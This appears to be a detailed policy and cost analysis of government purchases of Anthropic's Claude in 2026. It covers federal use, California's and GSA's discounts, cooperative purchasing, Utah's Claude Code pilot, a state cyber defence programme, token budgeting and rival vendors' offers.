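HHS is the only federal department that has publicly confirmed using Claude in late 2026. It referred to its "existing Claude deployment" in its October notice, and *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the planned award would keep Claude running for its workforce. Within HHS, the FDA's Elsa chatbot is a partial exception because it was moving to Gemini.

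The evidence for other agencies is older or less direct.

| Agency | Evidence of use after the March injunction |
|---|---|
| HHS | Its own notice of October 2026 |
| GSA | Its promise in April to restore Claude to GSA Chat and its external services |
| NASA | News reports, cited by the California court, that it had begun deploying Mythos |
| National Security Agency | The same news reports, although it belongs to the Defense Department |

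The Treasury, the State Department, the Office of Personnel Management and Veterans Affairs used or tested Claude before February and then dropped or suspended it. None appears to have said publicly that it has started using Claude again. Some probably have started again, given the growth Anthropic reports, but an agency has little reason to announce that it has resumed using a product the president told it to stop using.

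The inventories of AI uses that agencies publish every year may provide a better list. The 2026 inventories should show which agencies returned to Claude after the injunction, though they will probably have the same gaps as the 2025 ones.

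## State, local, tribal and territorial governments

State and local governments never had the $1 offer, and until October 2026 most had to ask Anthropic's sales team what Claude would cost. California got a discount before the others by negotiating its own in June.

### California's agreement of June 2026

On 29 June 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California's state agencies, cities and counties could buy Claude at a 50% discount "per seat" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). Anthropic also provides free training, technical help and advice from its developers on fitting Claude into an agency's work. The announcement did not give the dollar price or the length of the contract.

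California's state departments buy Claude through SITeS, a new online portal where the California Department of Technology lists shared tools and their prices. Tiffany Angulo, who runs statewide technology purchasing, says in the department's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) that a single agreement saves departments from "a lengthy procurement process". In August, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) described Claude as available to all state employees. That seems to mean only that any department may buy accounts for its staff, since each department still has to pay for them.

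The conditions of the California deal apply mostly to the agencies, not to Anthropic. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* reported that the state would review uses case by case under its AI policies, and that agencies would remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy. Newsom also said AI should not replace state workers. A city that buys at the same price probably has to do its own review, because the state's internal policies don't normally cover city departments.

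California was already using Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles used it to shorten waiting times, and the Department of Health Care Services used it for internal work on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Two other departments used it to find and fix flaws in state software. Developers had also used it to help build Poppy, the state's AI assistant for employees. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026), Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, expected "a lot of departments" to move their existing use to the new contract. Some of the benefit was therefore a lower price for something the state was already buying.

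Given said the state made the deal because it expected to use Claude more and wanted the best possible price. Newsom's office talked about better services and Anthropic being a California company.

Neither reason has much to do with the federal dispute, but the timing made the deal look political. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* contrasted the deal with the Trump administration's restrictions on the company. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 and the Defense Department's exclusion of Claude were both still in force, though the exclusion did not bind California.

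Newsom had drawn the contrast himself in March, four days after a judge blocked the federal ban, when he signed an order strengthening civil rights and privacy protections in California's AI purchases. His office titled the announcement *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). The June agreement built on that order. The politics may have made Newsom keener to announce the deal, but a customer as large as California could ask for half price for purely commercial reasons.

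### What the October agreement added

The October agreement gave governments outside California their own public discount of 40% on tokens, which lasts until January 2029 and has no minimum spend. It includes tribes and territories, which California's announcement did not mention. It also covers Claude for Government and the API, whereas California described its offer as a discount on seats for an AI assistant.

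Like federal agencies, many cities will probably find it easier to buy through the Schedule than from Anthropic directly, because a direct purchase may require them to run their own competition first.

### Cooperative purchasing, step by step

State and local governments can use the Schedule through a programme called cooperative purchasing. The Congressional Research Service's *GSA’s Federal Supply Schedule*, a guide from Congress's research staff, traces it to section 502(c) of title 40 of the US Code. That section lets GSA open the Schedule to these governments for two kinds of goods and services: information technology, and law enforcement and security equipment. A city can therefore order Claude this way but not, in ordinary times, the office chairs in the same catalogue. (Other programmes open more of the catalogue after disasters and during public health emergencies.)

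Under the law, any state, local, regional or tribal government is eligible, as are bodies that belong to one, such as school districts and public universities. The law's definition does not name territories, but GSA lists them as eligible buyers of Claude.

For a city that wants Claude, the process looks like this:

1. The city's purchasing office checks that state and city rules allow it to order from a contract that another government negotiated.
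2. It looks up the seller in eLibrary, GSA's online list of Schedule contracts. GSA's *Cooperative Purchasing*, an older guide, told buyers to look for a "Coop Purch" logo beside the seller's name. Pavilion, a company with a search tool for public contracts, advises buyers to check the item as well, because a seller may offer only some of its products to state and local governments.
3. It gets quotes. GSA recommends the procedures that federal agencies follow, but the city has to follow its own.
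4. An authorised official places the order and writes the Schedule contract number on it. The number confirms that the city is buying through GSA.
5. The seller accepts or declines. It has five days to decline an order, or 24 hours if the city pays by credit card.

Most of the Schedule contract's terms then apply to the order. The city can add its own terms, such as a rule on keeping public records, if they don't conflict with the contract.

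A city is eligible for the discount but not entitled to it, because the seller may decline the order. A reseller has little reason to turn away a simple order, but it might refuse one that has unusual legal terms or is too small to be worth the paperwork.

Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission used the programme to buy an IT product through the Schedule after finding that none of the contracts Florida had negotiated for its own agencies met its needs (GSA, 2024). A state office that wants Claude may well also check its state's contracts before turning to the Schedule.

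### What can still prevent a purchase

State law is the first obstacle because Congress let GSA open the Schedule without overriding any state's purchasing rules. A city that must get three written quotes or a council vote for purchases above a certain amount must still do so. According to GSA, a buyer using grant money must follow both its local rules and the grantor's. For example, a tribe paying for Claude from a federal health grant would have to check whether the grant covers software and what kind of competition it requires.

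Paying by use is also awkward for local budgets. Suppose a city council approves $36,000 for the year and staff use $3,000 of Claude a month. If the city's programmers start using Claude Code after six months and the monthly bill doubles, the money runs out at the end of the ninth month. The city then has to ask the council for more money or stop using Claude. GSA's advice to set usage limits probably matters more to a small city than to a federal department, because a small city has less money to move from other parts of its budget.

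Security rules vary more among states than among federal agencies. FedRAMP is a federal programme, so states decide whether to require it. Some use GovRAMP, a non-profit formerly called StateRAMP, which reviews cloud services for state and local governments against much the same controls. Texas has its own programme, TX-RAMP.

Claude for Government should pass these reviews fairly easily because it already has FedRAMP High authorisation. A buyer whose state requires GovRAMP should still check that the exact product is on GovRAMP's list. Approval is harder for Claude Enterprise, which a strict state could reject because it lacks FedRAMP authorisation.

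Some state and local data also comes under federal rules, no matter who holds it. Police departments with records from FBI databases and state tax offices with federal tax returns must meet federal security requirements. They would probably need Claude for Government or an authorised cloud service, even if their state's own rules are relaxed.

### Two cities compared

A California city can apparently choose between the state's discount and GSA's. Which is better depends on how much the city's staff use Claude and on what each discount covers. Neither announcement makes the coverage entirely clear.

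The table shows monthly costs for a city that buys Claude Enterprise for 100 staff, at the usual fee of $20 per user plus usage. Light use means $10 of tokens per person at the ordinary price, and heavy use means $60.

| Discount | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| California: 50% off user fees only | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| California: 50% off fees and tokens | $1,500 | $4,000 |
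| GSA: 40% off tokens only | $2,600 | $5,600 |
| GSA: 40% off fees and tokens | $1,800 | $4,800 |

Read narrowly, California's discount covers only seat fees and GSA's covers only usage. In that case, California's offer is cheaper until usage reaches $25 per person per month, and GSA's is cheaper above that. The phrase "per seat" suggests that the narrow reading of California's offer is right, although the state's technology department described it only as a 50% discount on Claude. If Anthropic has dropped user fees for buyers under the GSA agreement, GSA's offer is cheaper at any level of use, unless California's discount also covers tokens.

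The city could use the state's price for office staff who occasionally ask Claude for a draft, and GSA's for programmers or for software that uses the API. GSA's discount also suits a department that needs Claude for Government, which has no user fee, so a per-seat discount would not lower its price. Neither announcement suggests that a city can combine the two discounts on the same order.

A city in a state without its own agreement has fewer choices. It can buy at GSA's 40% discount, negotiate its own deal with Anthropic or pay the ordinary price. If both discounts are narrow or both are broad, it would pay $300 to $600 a month more than the California city for 100 light users, a modest amount for a city government.

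California's agreement includes free training for cities, which could easily be worth more than the difference in price. Anthropic has not said what its new adoption programme for governments will cost. A California city faces one extra uncertainty, because the state has not published an end date for its discount. If that discount ended early, the city could presumably use GSA's instead.

### Utah's pilot

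Utah's trial of Claude Code is the best-documented example of a state using Claude. In early 2026, months before the October agreement, the state's Division of Technology Services gave the tool to 34 software developers across 10 agencies for four weeks. It surveyed them soon after they started and again at the end. The results below come from Anthropic's *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, a paid interview on Axios with two Utah officials.

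| What developers reported | Share | Approximate number, if all 34 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working setup within 30 minutes | 80% | 27 |
| Had a "magic moment", or useful result, within an hour | 77% | 26 |
| Saved at least 20 hours over the four weeks | 71% | 24 |
| Saved more than 40 hours | 29% | 10 |

Almost nine in ten also said their role was shifting from doing each task themselves towards directing the work. Utah's technology leaders recommended Claude Code for the state's software developers generally.

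The setup figure is the most reliable, because people can usually remember whether a tool was working within half an hour. It is useful to governments where new software often takes much longer to install, but it doesn't show whether the tool improves anyone's work.

The time savings are harder to judge. To say that Claude saved 20 hours, a developer has to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. Developers who enjoy a new tool may guess too high, and they may leave out time they will later spend fixing code that Claude wrote. Utah had no comparison group of similar developers doing similar work without Claude Code, so the survey can't separate the tool's effect from that of an easier month or the extra attention of a pilot.

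Christian Napier, Utah's director of AI, also described the result as "a 25% time-reclaimed metric". Forty hours is a quarter of four 40-hour weeks, so the figure fits the ten or so developers who reported the largest savings. It does not apply to all 34, since about 29% saved less than 20 hours.

A larger trial in Britain produced a similar estimate. The UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* reported that more than 1,000 technical staff in 50 departments saved almost an hour a day with AI coding assistants. Utah's twenty hours, spread over four working weeks, is also an hour a day. The British result makes Utah's figure more believable, but it is weaker support if the British staff also estimated their own savings.

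Utah's results are good evidence that most of the developers found Claude Code easy to start with and thought it helped them. They are weak evidence of how many hours the state would save, and they don't measure the quality of the code at all. Napier was frank about this risk in GovTech's *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah*, where he warned that developers could easily use such tools to "build really buggy solutions" and called for common standards. (GovTech counted 11 agencies in the pilot, not 10.)

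A state that wanted a more reliable answer could randomly assign half of its developers to start using Claude a month later and compare how much tested, working code each group finished. This trial would cost little more than Utah's survey.

### Other state examples

Anthropic gave three more examples from states in its October announcement, without naming the states:

- A chief information officer said Claude helped staff respond to a ransomware attack in 8 minutes, when this usually took two to three days.
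- A developer moved nearly 900 API methods, the individual functions that other software can call, to a new framework in two days. The state had planned a month for the work.
- An IT director used Claude Code to document 12 old collections of code, including 467 database tables, and found 27 risks.

The last example is probably the most useful to other governments, since many of them rely on old software that few current employees understand. The ransomware figure depends heavily on what "respond" means. An office could identify and isolate an infected computer in 8 minutes, but restoring its files would normally take much longer. The two-day project looks fast compared with the original plan, though IT departments often schedule extra time.

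Maryland is the clearest example of a state using Claude to serve the public. In June 2025, it launched a bilingual chatbot for SUN Bucks, which helps families buy food for children in the summer. Anthropic says the chatbot makes information easier to find for more than 600,000 people who receive the benefit, though the number who have used it is likely much smaller. Maryland later announced a wider partnership with Anthropic that included work on child poverty and access to housing.

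In May 2026, Anthropic and the non-profit Code for America began working on a tool that uses Claude to help staff interpret the rules of SNAP, the federal food benefit that states administer. The work is similar to that of the benefits office in the earlier example, and the caseworker still makes the decision.

### The cyber defence programme

Anthropic offered these governments security help before it offered them a national discount. In May 2026, more than 100 senior technology officials attended its cybersecurity briefings, a spokesperson told Jenkins (2026). Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, told Jenkins he worried that states could not build defences fast enough. Some experts expected hackers to gain access to the most advanced models within six to nine months.

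In June, Anthropic launched a cyber defence programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $15 million in Claude credits. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. They also get written guides, weekly training and support from Anthropic's engineers. Larger local bodies that run power, water, transport or ports can apply for additional places. California and Texas were the first states to join.

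GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) said the first group would have at most 100 members. Its headline wrongly suggested that they would test Mythos. StateScoop reported that participants would use publicly available products such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Code, and that Anthropic kept the programme separate from the one that gave selected organisations access to Mythos.

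The programme arrived when many governments were short of help. StateScoop linked it to federal cuts that affected a cybersecurity grant programme for states and cities and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns them about threats. Credits can pay for some of the same work, such as searching for flaws, but they are a poor replacement for a grant that a city could spend on staff or equipment. The $15 million total is also small for a country with roughly 90,000 local governments, since it would pay for only 150 awards of $100,000.

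By late October, more than half of the states and some of the largest localities had taken part, according to Anthropic. The company has published few results. It said that one state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours, but not how serious they were or how many the state had fixed. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a wider Cyber Mission, which includes protecting government systems and sending engineers to help defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

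The credits may also bring in customers. A city that has spent a few months scanning its software with Claude must pay to continue once the credits run out, as federal agencies had to when the $1 offer ended. The city is in a better position than those agencies were, because it knows about the 40% discount in advance and the programme is narrow enough that another company's model could take over the scanning.

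### Who has bought at the new price

Anthropic did not name any state, city, tribe or territory as a buyer when it announced the October agreement. The examples in the announcement all describe earlier use of Claude.

Utah is a plausible early buyer because its officials had already recommended wider use of Claude Code, which uses many tokens, so the discount could save the state a lot. The governments in the cyber defence programme are also good candidates, especially those that have used up their credits. Cities and states often publish council agendas and contract records, so the first purchases may appear there before Anthropic or GSA announces them.

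## What a 40% discount is worth

Anthropic estimated that the October agreement would save the government $1 billion, but it did not explain the figure. At 40% off, a saving of that size implies that governments will spend about $1.5 billion on Claude after the discount. An agency's savings depend mainly on how many of its staff use Claude heavily, and a change in that number can easily affect its bill more than the discount does.

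### The $1 billion estimate

If the $1 billion saving is 40% of the bill at list price, the whole bill would be $2.5 billion. Governments would pay the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $56 million a month over 27 months.

This assumes that the estimate covers the full 27 months and that buyers get 40% off everything. Other assumptions give quite different results.

| Assumption | Total paid | Average per month |
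|---|---|---|
| 27 months, 40% off the whole bill | $1.5 billion | $56 million |
| 12 months, 40% off the whole bill | $1.5 billion | $125 million |
| 27 months, 30% off the whole bill because user fees stay at full price | $2.3 billion | $86 million |

The calculation also assumes that governments would use just as much Claude at full price, which is probably its weakest point. If they instead had a fixed budget of $1.5 billion for Claude, the discount would get them two-thirds more use, which is valuable, but it wouldn't save them any money.

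Anthropic probably expects use to grow quickly. It counts about 500 government organisations as customers, so $56 million a month would be an average of $1.3 million a year each. Most town halls will spend far less, so a few large departments would have to spend tens of millions. If spending rose steadily from almost nothing, it would have to reach about $110 million a month by January 2029 to average $56 million.

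The figure may also be rough. GSA (2025) promised the same "up to $1 billion" in savings when it announced an agreement with Amazon Web Services.

The discount will not lower spending at federal agencies that had the $1 offer, since they were paying almost nothing. It looks better compared with what businesses pay. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, Anthropic's large customers typically got 10% to 15% off API prices until the company changed its plans in May 2026, and the new plans include no such discount. Anthropic still negotiates volume discounts case by case, so some companies may privately pay less. But a small agency would be unlikely to negotiate 40% off on its own.

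### A budget for 1,000 staff

Anthropic's prices vary by model, and the tokens a model writes cost five times as much as those it reads. The prices below are per million tokens. Those for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of early October 2026. The Fable price is from 9 November and comes from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | List price, read / written | With 40% off |
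|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.60 / $3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1.20 / $6 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2.40 / $12 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4.80 / $24 |

A million tokens is about 750,000 English words.

The agency from the first example had 950 office staff who each used a million tokens a month and 50 programmers who each used 40 million. Suppose the office staff use Sonnet 5.5, and that for each person it reads 800,000 tokens and writes 200,000. At list price, the reading costs $1.60 and the writing $2.00, or $3.60 per person a month. The programmers use Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, which reads far more than it writes because it has to go through existing code. If it reads 38 million tokens and writes 2 million, each programmer's use costs $152 plus $40, or $192 a month.

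| Yearly cost | List price | With 40% off tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 950 office staff | $41,000 | $25,000 |
| 50 programmers | $115,000 | $69,000 |
| All tokens | $156,000 | $94,000 |
| Tokens plus $20 per user per month | $396,000 | $334,000 |

The third row shows the whole bill for Claude for Government, which has no user fee, if it charges the same token prices as the API. The last row shows the bill for Claude Enterprise if governments still pay its full user fee, in which case the agency would save only 16%. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that the fee includes no usage and that customers pay it for a year at a time. So an agency that orders 1,000 accounts and finds that only 300 people want one may have to keep paying for the other 700 until renewal.

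Under the $1 offer, this agency would have paid $1. The new price for the office staff is still low, at about $26 per person per year. The programmers account for nearly three-quarters of the cost, but they could not have worked this way within the limits of the standard $1 account. Part of the increase from $1 to $94,000 therefore pays for a better service.

The programmers' use is the most uncertain part of the budget. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with the older Opus 5 uses 65,000 tokens and costs about 70 cents. Each programmer in the budget uses as many tokens a month as 600 of those sessions, or nearly four running at a time throughout the working day. That is realistic for someone who gives work to several agents at once, but a programmer who only asks for occasional help would cost much less.

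The agency could also pay less without changing how people work. A coding agent repeatedly reads the same files and instructions, and Anthropic charges much less when the model can reuse text it has recently processed (prompt caching). If 90% of what the programmers' agents read came from the cache, each programmer would cost about $66 a month at list price, including the extra charge for storing the text. That is two-thirds less than without caching, a larger reduction than the government discount. The agency's discounted bill would fall from $94,000 to about $48,000.

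Anthropic also takes 50% off API prices for requests sent in batches, which would suit an office with work that can wait, such as sorting thousands of public comments overnight. Neither Anthropic nor GSA has said whether the government discount applies on top of this. If it does, the office would pay 30% of the ordinary price.

Some charges can reduce the value of the discount. Customers who require Anthropic to process their data only in the United States pay 10% more on recent models, and many agencies may want or need that. A 40% discount on the higher rate is 34% off the standard rate. Claude's web searches through the API cost $10 per thousand, in addition to the tokens, and a discount that covers only tokens would not reduce that fee.

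### What happens when list prices change

Thirteen days after the October announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1. An agency with the discount would pay $4.80 per million tokens read by the new model, also 20% less than the $6 it would have paid for the old one. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the release as part of a continuing price war between AI companies.

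Most earlier changes also reduced prices. Opus 5.5 costs 73% less per token than Opus 4.1, and Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less than Sonnet 4. A customer who moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5 would have saved more per token than the 40% government discount saves. The exception is Haiku 4.5, which costs 25% more than Haiku 3.5.

Prices could also go up, and Anthropic tells Enterprise customers that it can change them at its discretion. A rise large enough to cancel the discount seems unlikely while competitors are cutting prices, but the market could change a lot in 27 months.

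Bills can also rise while the list price stays the same. A model splits text into tokens with a program called a tokenizer, and a new tokenizer may split the same text into more tokens. Josh Bersin's *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* noted in 2026 that Anthropic had adopted a new tokenizer, which could add to customers' costs. If a letter went from 1,000 tokens to 1,300, an agency would pay 30% more to process it. An agency can check for this by running the same documents through the old and new models before it switches.

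### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

The price per token is a fairly poor guide to the cost of a finished task. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to real software are good enough to accept, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 scored nearly the same at its "Max" setting but cost $12.82 per task, even though its tokens were half the price. Fable's Max setting cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than a cheaper setting.

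With the discount, those three costs would be about $4, $8 and $27. An agency that always chose the highest setting would pay far more with 40% off than an agency that chose settings carefully would pay at list price. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on one coding test, so they are a poor guide to the cost of drafting letters, but they show why an agency should measure cost per task in its own trial before choosing a model.

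As tokens get cheaper, people also tend to use more of them. In March, Gartner (2026) estimated that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. It expected customers' token use to rise faster than the cost per token fell, and AI companies to keep part of the savings from cheaper computing. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the computing cost of each "agentic workflow", a multi-step job done by an AI agent, would rise more than fivefold through 2028.

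If an agency's costs rose fivefold, its discounted bill would be three times what it originally paid at list price. A much smaller increase would cancel the saving. In the agency of 1,000, if another 50 people started using coding agents as heavily as the programmers, the discounted bill would rise from $94,000 to $162,000, slightly more than the agency would have paid at list price with the original 50 heavy users.

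If the extra 50 people finish work that would otherwise need a contractor, the agency may save much more than the additional $68,000 it spends on Claude. But it has to secure that money before the work starts.

### Can an agency predict its bill?

Gartner and Forrester both object, for different reasons, that paying by use makes budgets hard to plan. Gartner's complaint about unclear billing applies only partly to Claude, because Anthropic publishes detailed prices. But customers cannot easily predict how many tokens a job will take. For example, when an agency's software lets Claude operate a web browser, the instructions alone add about 6,600 tokens to a request.

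Forrester is more concerned about who bears the risk. Anthropic used to charge large customers $40 or $200 per user per month, with usage included. Heavy use by agents and automated scripts made those prices hard to sustain, so in May Anthropic began charging for usage separately. Tracy Woo of Forrester wrote that this left customers to manage and forecast their own usage, and that many Forrester clients had reacted badly. She also said that Anthropic's actions were in line with the rest of the market.

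In June, Gartner (2026) went further and predicted that by 2028 AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary. The heavy users in the example cost about $2,300 a year each at list price, so their use would have to grow roughly 50-fold to match a salary of $120,000. Such a rise in two years would be extraordinary but not absurd, given that Anthropic reports 20-fold growth in a single year across federal civilian agencies. However, that growth probably includes many new users, whereas Gartner's prediction requires each developer to use far more.

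GSA responds that the new price "scales with actual use", as Wilkinson reported. This solves the problem of paying for unused accounts. A department that pays $20 a month for each of 1,000 accounts, 600 of which nobody uses, wastes $144,000 a year, and paying by use would avoid that waste. But Gartner and Forrester worry that a price that rises with use is hard to predict, and GSA has not addressed that concern.

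The agreement does remove one of the risks Woo described. She warned companies against committing to heavy usage based on a vendor's forecast. Government buyers have no minimum commitment, so they can start with a small order and base the next one on their actual usage. Their first forecast may still be badly wrong, but correcting it should cost little.

### Setting a limit

Agencies can also cap what they spend. Claude Enterprise lets administrators set one limit for the whole organisation and another for each person, and a person's use stops when either limit is reached. Administrators can choose which models each group may use and which one is the default. According to Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, administrators get alerts when spending reaches 75% and 90% of the organisation's limit. In Claude for Government, a department can divide prepaid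 usage among its agencies and set dollar caps for groups of staff.

The agency of 1,000 expects to pay about $7,800 a month for tokens after the discount. It could set its overall limit at $10,000 a month and give each programmer a limit of $150. The programmers could then spend at most $7,500, which leaves $2,500 for everyone else, who should need about $2,050. If the limits count discounted dollars, the agency's tokens cannot cost more than $120,000 a year.

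Without the individual limits, a few programmers could use up the whole $10,000 and leave a caseworker without Claude for the last week of the month. Claude Enterprise customers who sign up online buy credits in advance, and everyone loses access when the shared balance runs out. Those who buy through Anthropic's sales team get a monthly invoice for what they used, so forgetting to set a limit leads to a large bill instead. Anthropic also shows administrators how many days of use their staff lost to limits, which should help them see whether a limit is too low.

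These controls largely prevent overspending at agencies that set them up. They don't help a budget office estimate how much Claude its agency will want next year, which it has to do when it requests money.

### GSA's savings totals

GSA has published steadily larger totals for what OneGov has saved.

| Date | Claimed total |
|---|---|
| Undated, probably early 2026 | $800 million |
| April 2026 | $1.1 billion |
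| 16 July 2026 | $1.18 billion |
| 10 September 2026 | $1.68 billion |
| 27 October 2026 | More than $1.8 billion |

The April figure, from GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*, covered 20 agreements. The total had grown by about $80 million when Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch gave the July figure, which MeriTalk reported. It grew by another $500 million in the next eight weeks. GSA did not explain the increase when it announced the September total. Agencies may have placed many orders near the end of the federal fiscal year, or GSA may have added savings it had not counted before.

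GSA has not published a method either, but two of its officials, Larry Hale and Kyra Stewart, told an industry event that the savings came largely through "cost avoidance", according to MeriTalk. This usually means the difference between what an agency paid and what it would otherwise have paid. The second figure is always an estimate, and for a $1 product it accounts for nearly all of the saving.

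The department that gave all 60,000 of its staff an account for $1 would have paid $14.4 million a year at $20 per user per month, and GSA could count that as avoided costs. But if the department would have bought only 5,000 accounts at that price, it really avoided $1.2 million a year, though both calculations are defensible in their way.

The September total suggests that GSA used something closer to the larger kind of estimate. GSA attributed about $1.4 billion to AI agreements that had given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to the tools, or about $400 per person. That equals ten months of the $40-a-month account that Anthropic used to sell to businesses. GSA may therefore have counted something like a full commercial subscription for everyone with access, whether or not they used it. This is an inference from two rounded numbers, and GSA could have reached the total another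 way. The 3.5 million figure is well above the size of the federal civilian workforce, so it must include military personnel or count some people more than once.

No audit of these totals appears to be public. GSA's inspector general would be an obvious choice to do one, since it already reviews the agency's programmes and contracts. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) records 23 reports, with more than $360 million in recommended savings, for the six months to March 2026. An auditor would need the comparison price GSA used in each agreement, the number of accounts or amount of usage it counted, and evidence of what agencies would have bought without the deal.

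Savings under the October agreement should be easier to check than those from the $1 offer. An invoice can show how many tokens an agency used, their list price and the amount taken off. GSA could add up the invoices and compare the total with Anthropic's $1 billion figure, though it would still have to guess how much Claude agencies would have used at full price. The total would also rise with usage, since each additional $600 agencies spent would count as another $400 saved.

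## Rival offers and what followed the agreement

The value of Anthropic's 40% discount also depends on what its competitors charge. Of the five AI companies on GSA's *Buy SI* page in late November 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI charged by the token. Federal agencies could still get Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the AI search tool Perplexity for less than $1 per agency.

### The offers since August 2025

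The table combines GSA's announcements, August catalogue and November price list. It leaves out Amazon, whose offer is mainly cloud computing credits.

| Company and product | First price | Current price | End date | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | $1 per agency (August 2025) | 50% off tokens | 31 December 2028 | All levels of government |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 (August 2025), per user in GSA's catalogue but per agency according to Anthropic | 40% off tokens | 31 January 2029 | All levels, except the Defense Department |
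| Google, Gemini | $0.47 per agency (August 2025) | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | Federal |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for up to a year with a G5 subscription (September 2025) | 50% off in year 2, 25% off in year 3 | Sign-up until September 2026 | Federal |
| Meta, Llama | Free (September 2025) | Free | None given | Federal |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency (September 2025) | $0.42 per agency | 14 March 2027 | Federal |
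| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency (November 2025) | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 | Federal |

The price per agency fell from $1 to $0.25 in less than four months, a saving of only 75 cents. The companies competed more on what their offers included. GSA advertised Grok's 18-month term as the longest of any OneGov AI agreement so far, and xAI promised engineers to help agencies set up Grok. GSA (2025) said Google's offer included image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and a way for staff to build their own AI agents.

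Perplexity lets users choose from several companies' models. GSA (2025) named Anthropic's among them, so agencies may have been able to use a Claude model as part of a 25-cent product. Perplexity may have changed its selection since President Trump's February 2026 order. GSA announced an 18-month term, which would run to May 2027, but now lists an end date in March, so the earlier date is safer for agencies to plan around.

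Microsoft offered Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, free for up to 12 months to existing users of G5, a premium government subscription (*Accelerating AI adoption for the US government*, 2025). According to GSA (2025), agencies could sign up until September 2026 and keep some discounts for up to 36 months. Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement* lists Copilot at 50% off in the second year and 25% off in the third.

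Llama is free because Meta lets anyone download it. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) says agencies can build software with it at no cost and keep full control of sensitive data. Agencies still need computers to run the model and people to maintain it, so a small agency could easily spend more on Llama than on modest use of Claude.

### Google's second extension

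GSA had listed 30 September 2026 as the end date for the $0.47 Gemini offer, and Google extended it to 15 November. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the offer expired that day and that two days later GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027. Google declined to comment, and GSA did not immediately respond.

Google may have needed more time to negotiate a longer agreement, as Anthropic probably did in September, or it may have wanted to keep its offer almost free while its two main rivals charged for use. The first explanation seems more likely, because a company trying to undercut its rivals would probably have announced the price in advance instead of letting the offer lapse for two days.

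The extension gives agencies a very cheap alternative to Claude, but only for the winter. In the earlier budget, 950 office staff used about $25,000 of Claude a year, or roughly $6,000 over three months. An agency could easily spend that much moving them to Gemini, and in March it might face a much higher price. But an agency that already has Gemini can use it for routine drafting and pay for Claude only where Claude does noticeably better.

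Google's offer also includes 20% off its own ("first-party") cloud services. Agencies can buy Claude through Google's Vertex AI, but the discount presumably doesn't apply to Claude because it is another company's model.

Google may want state and local customers too, although the $0.47 price is only for federal agencies. At its public sector conference on 20 October, it announced a version of Gemini that uses AI agents for government services (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*). All levels of government can try a preview.

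### Comparing 40% with 50%

OpenAI's 50% discount is larger than Anthropic's 40%, but each applies to the company's own prices. An agency pays 60% of the list price for Claude and 50% of the list price for ChatGPT. If both models use the same number of tokens, they cost the same when:

0.6 × Claude's list price = 0.5 × ChatGPT's list price

With 40% off Claude and 50% off ChatGPT, an agency would pay the same for both if Claude's list price were about 83% of ChatGPT's (0.5 ÷ 0.6). For example, if ChatGPT's list price were $12 per million tokens and Claude's were $10, the agency would pay $6 for either. If both were $10, it would pay $6 for Claude and $5 for ChatGPT, so Claude would cost 20% more.

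Both companies also sell several models, each with separate prices for the text it reads and the text it writes, so one company could be cheaper for searching long files and the other for drafting letters. An agency has to compare prices for the models it would use, based on its own mix of reading and writing.

The models are also unlikely to use the same number of tokens. Suppose the benefits office has 100,000 letters to sort and answer, both list prices are $10 per million tokens, and Claude needs fewer tokens per letter. These figures are invented, and the other model could just as well be the one that needs fewer tokens.

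| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per letter | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total tokens | 400 million | 500 million |
| Cost at list price | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost after the discount | $2,400 | $2,500 |

Claude is slightly cheaper in this example despite its smaller discount, because it uses a fifth fewer tokens than ChatGPT. At equal list prices, the two would cost the same if Claude used a sixth fewer.

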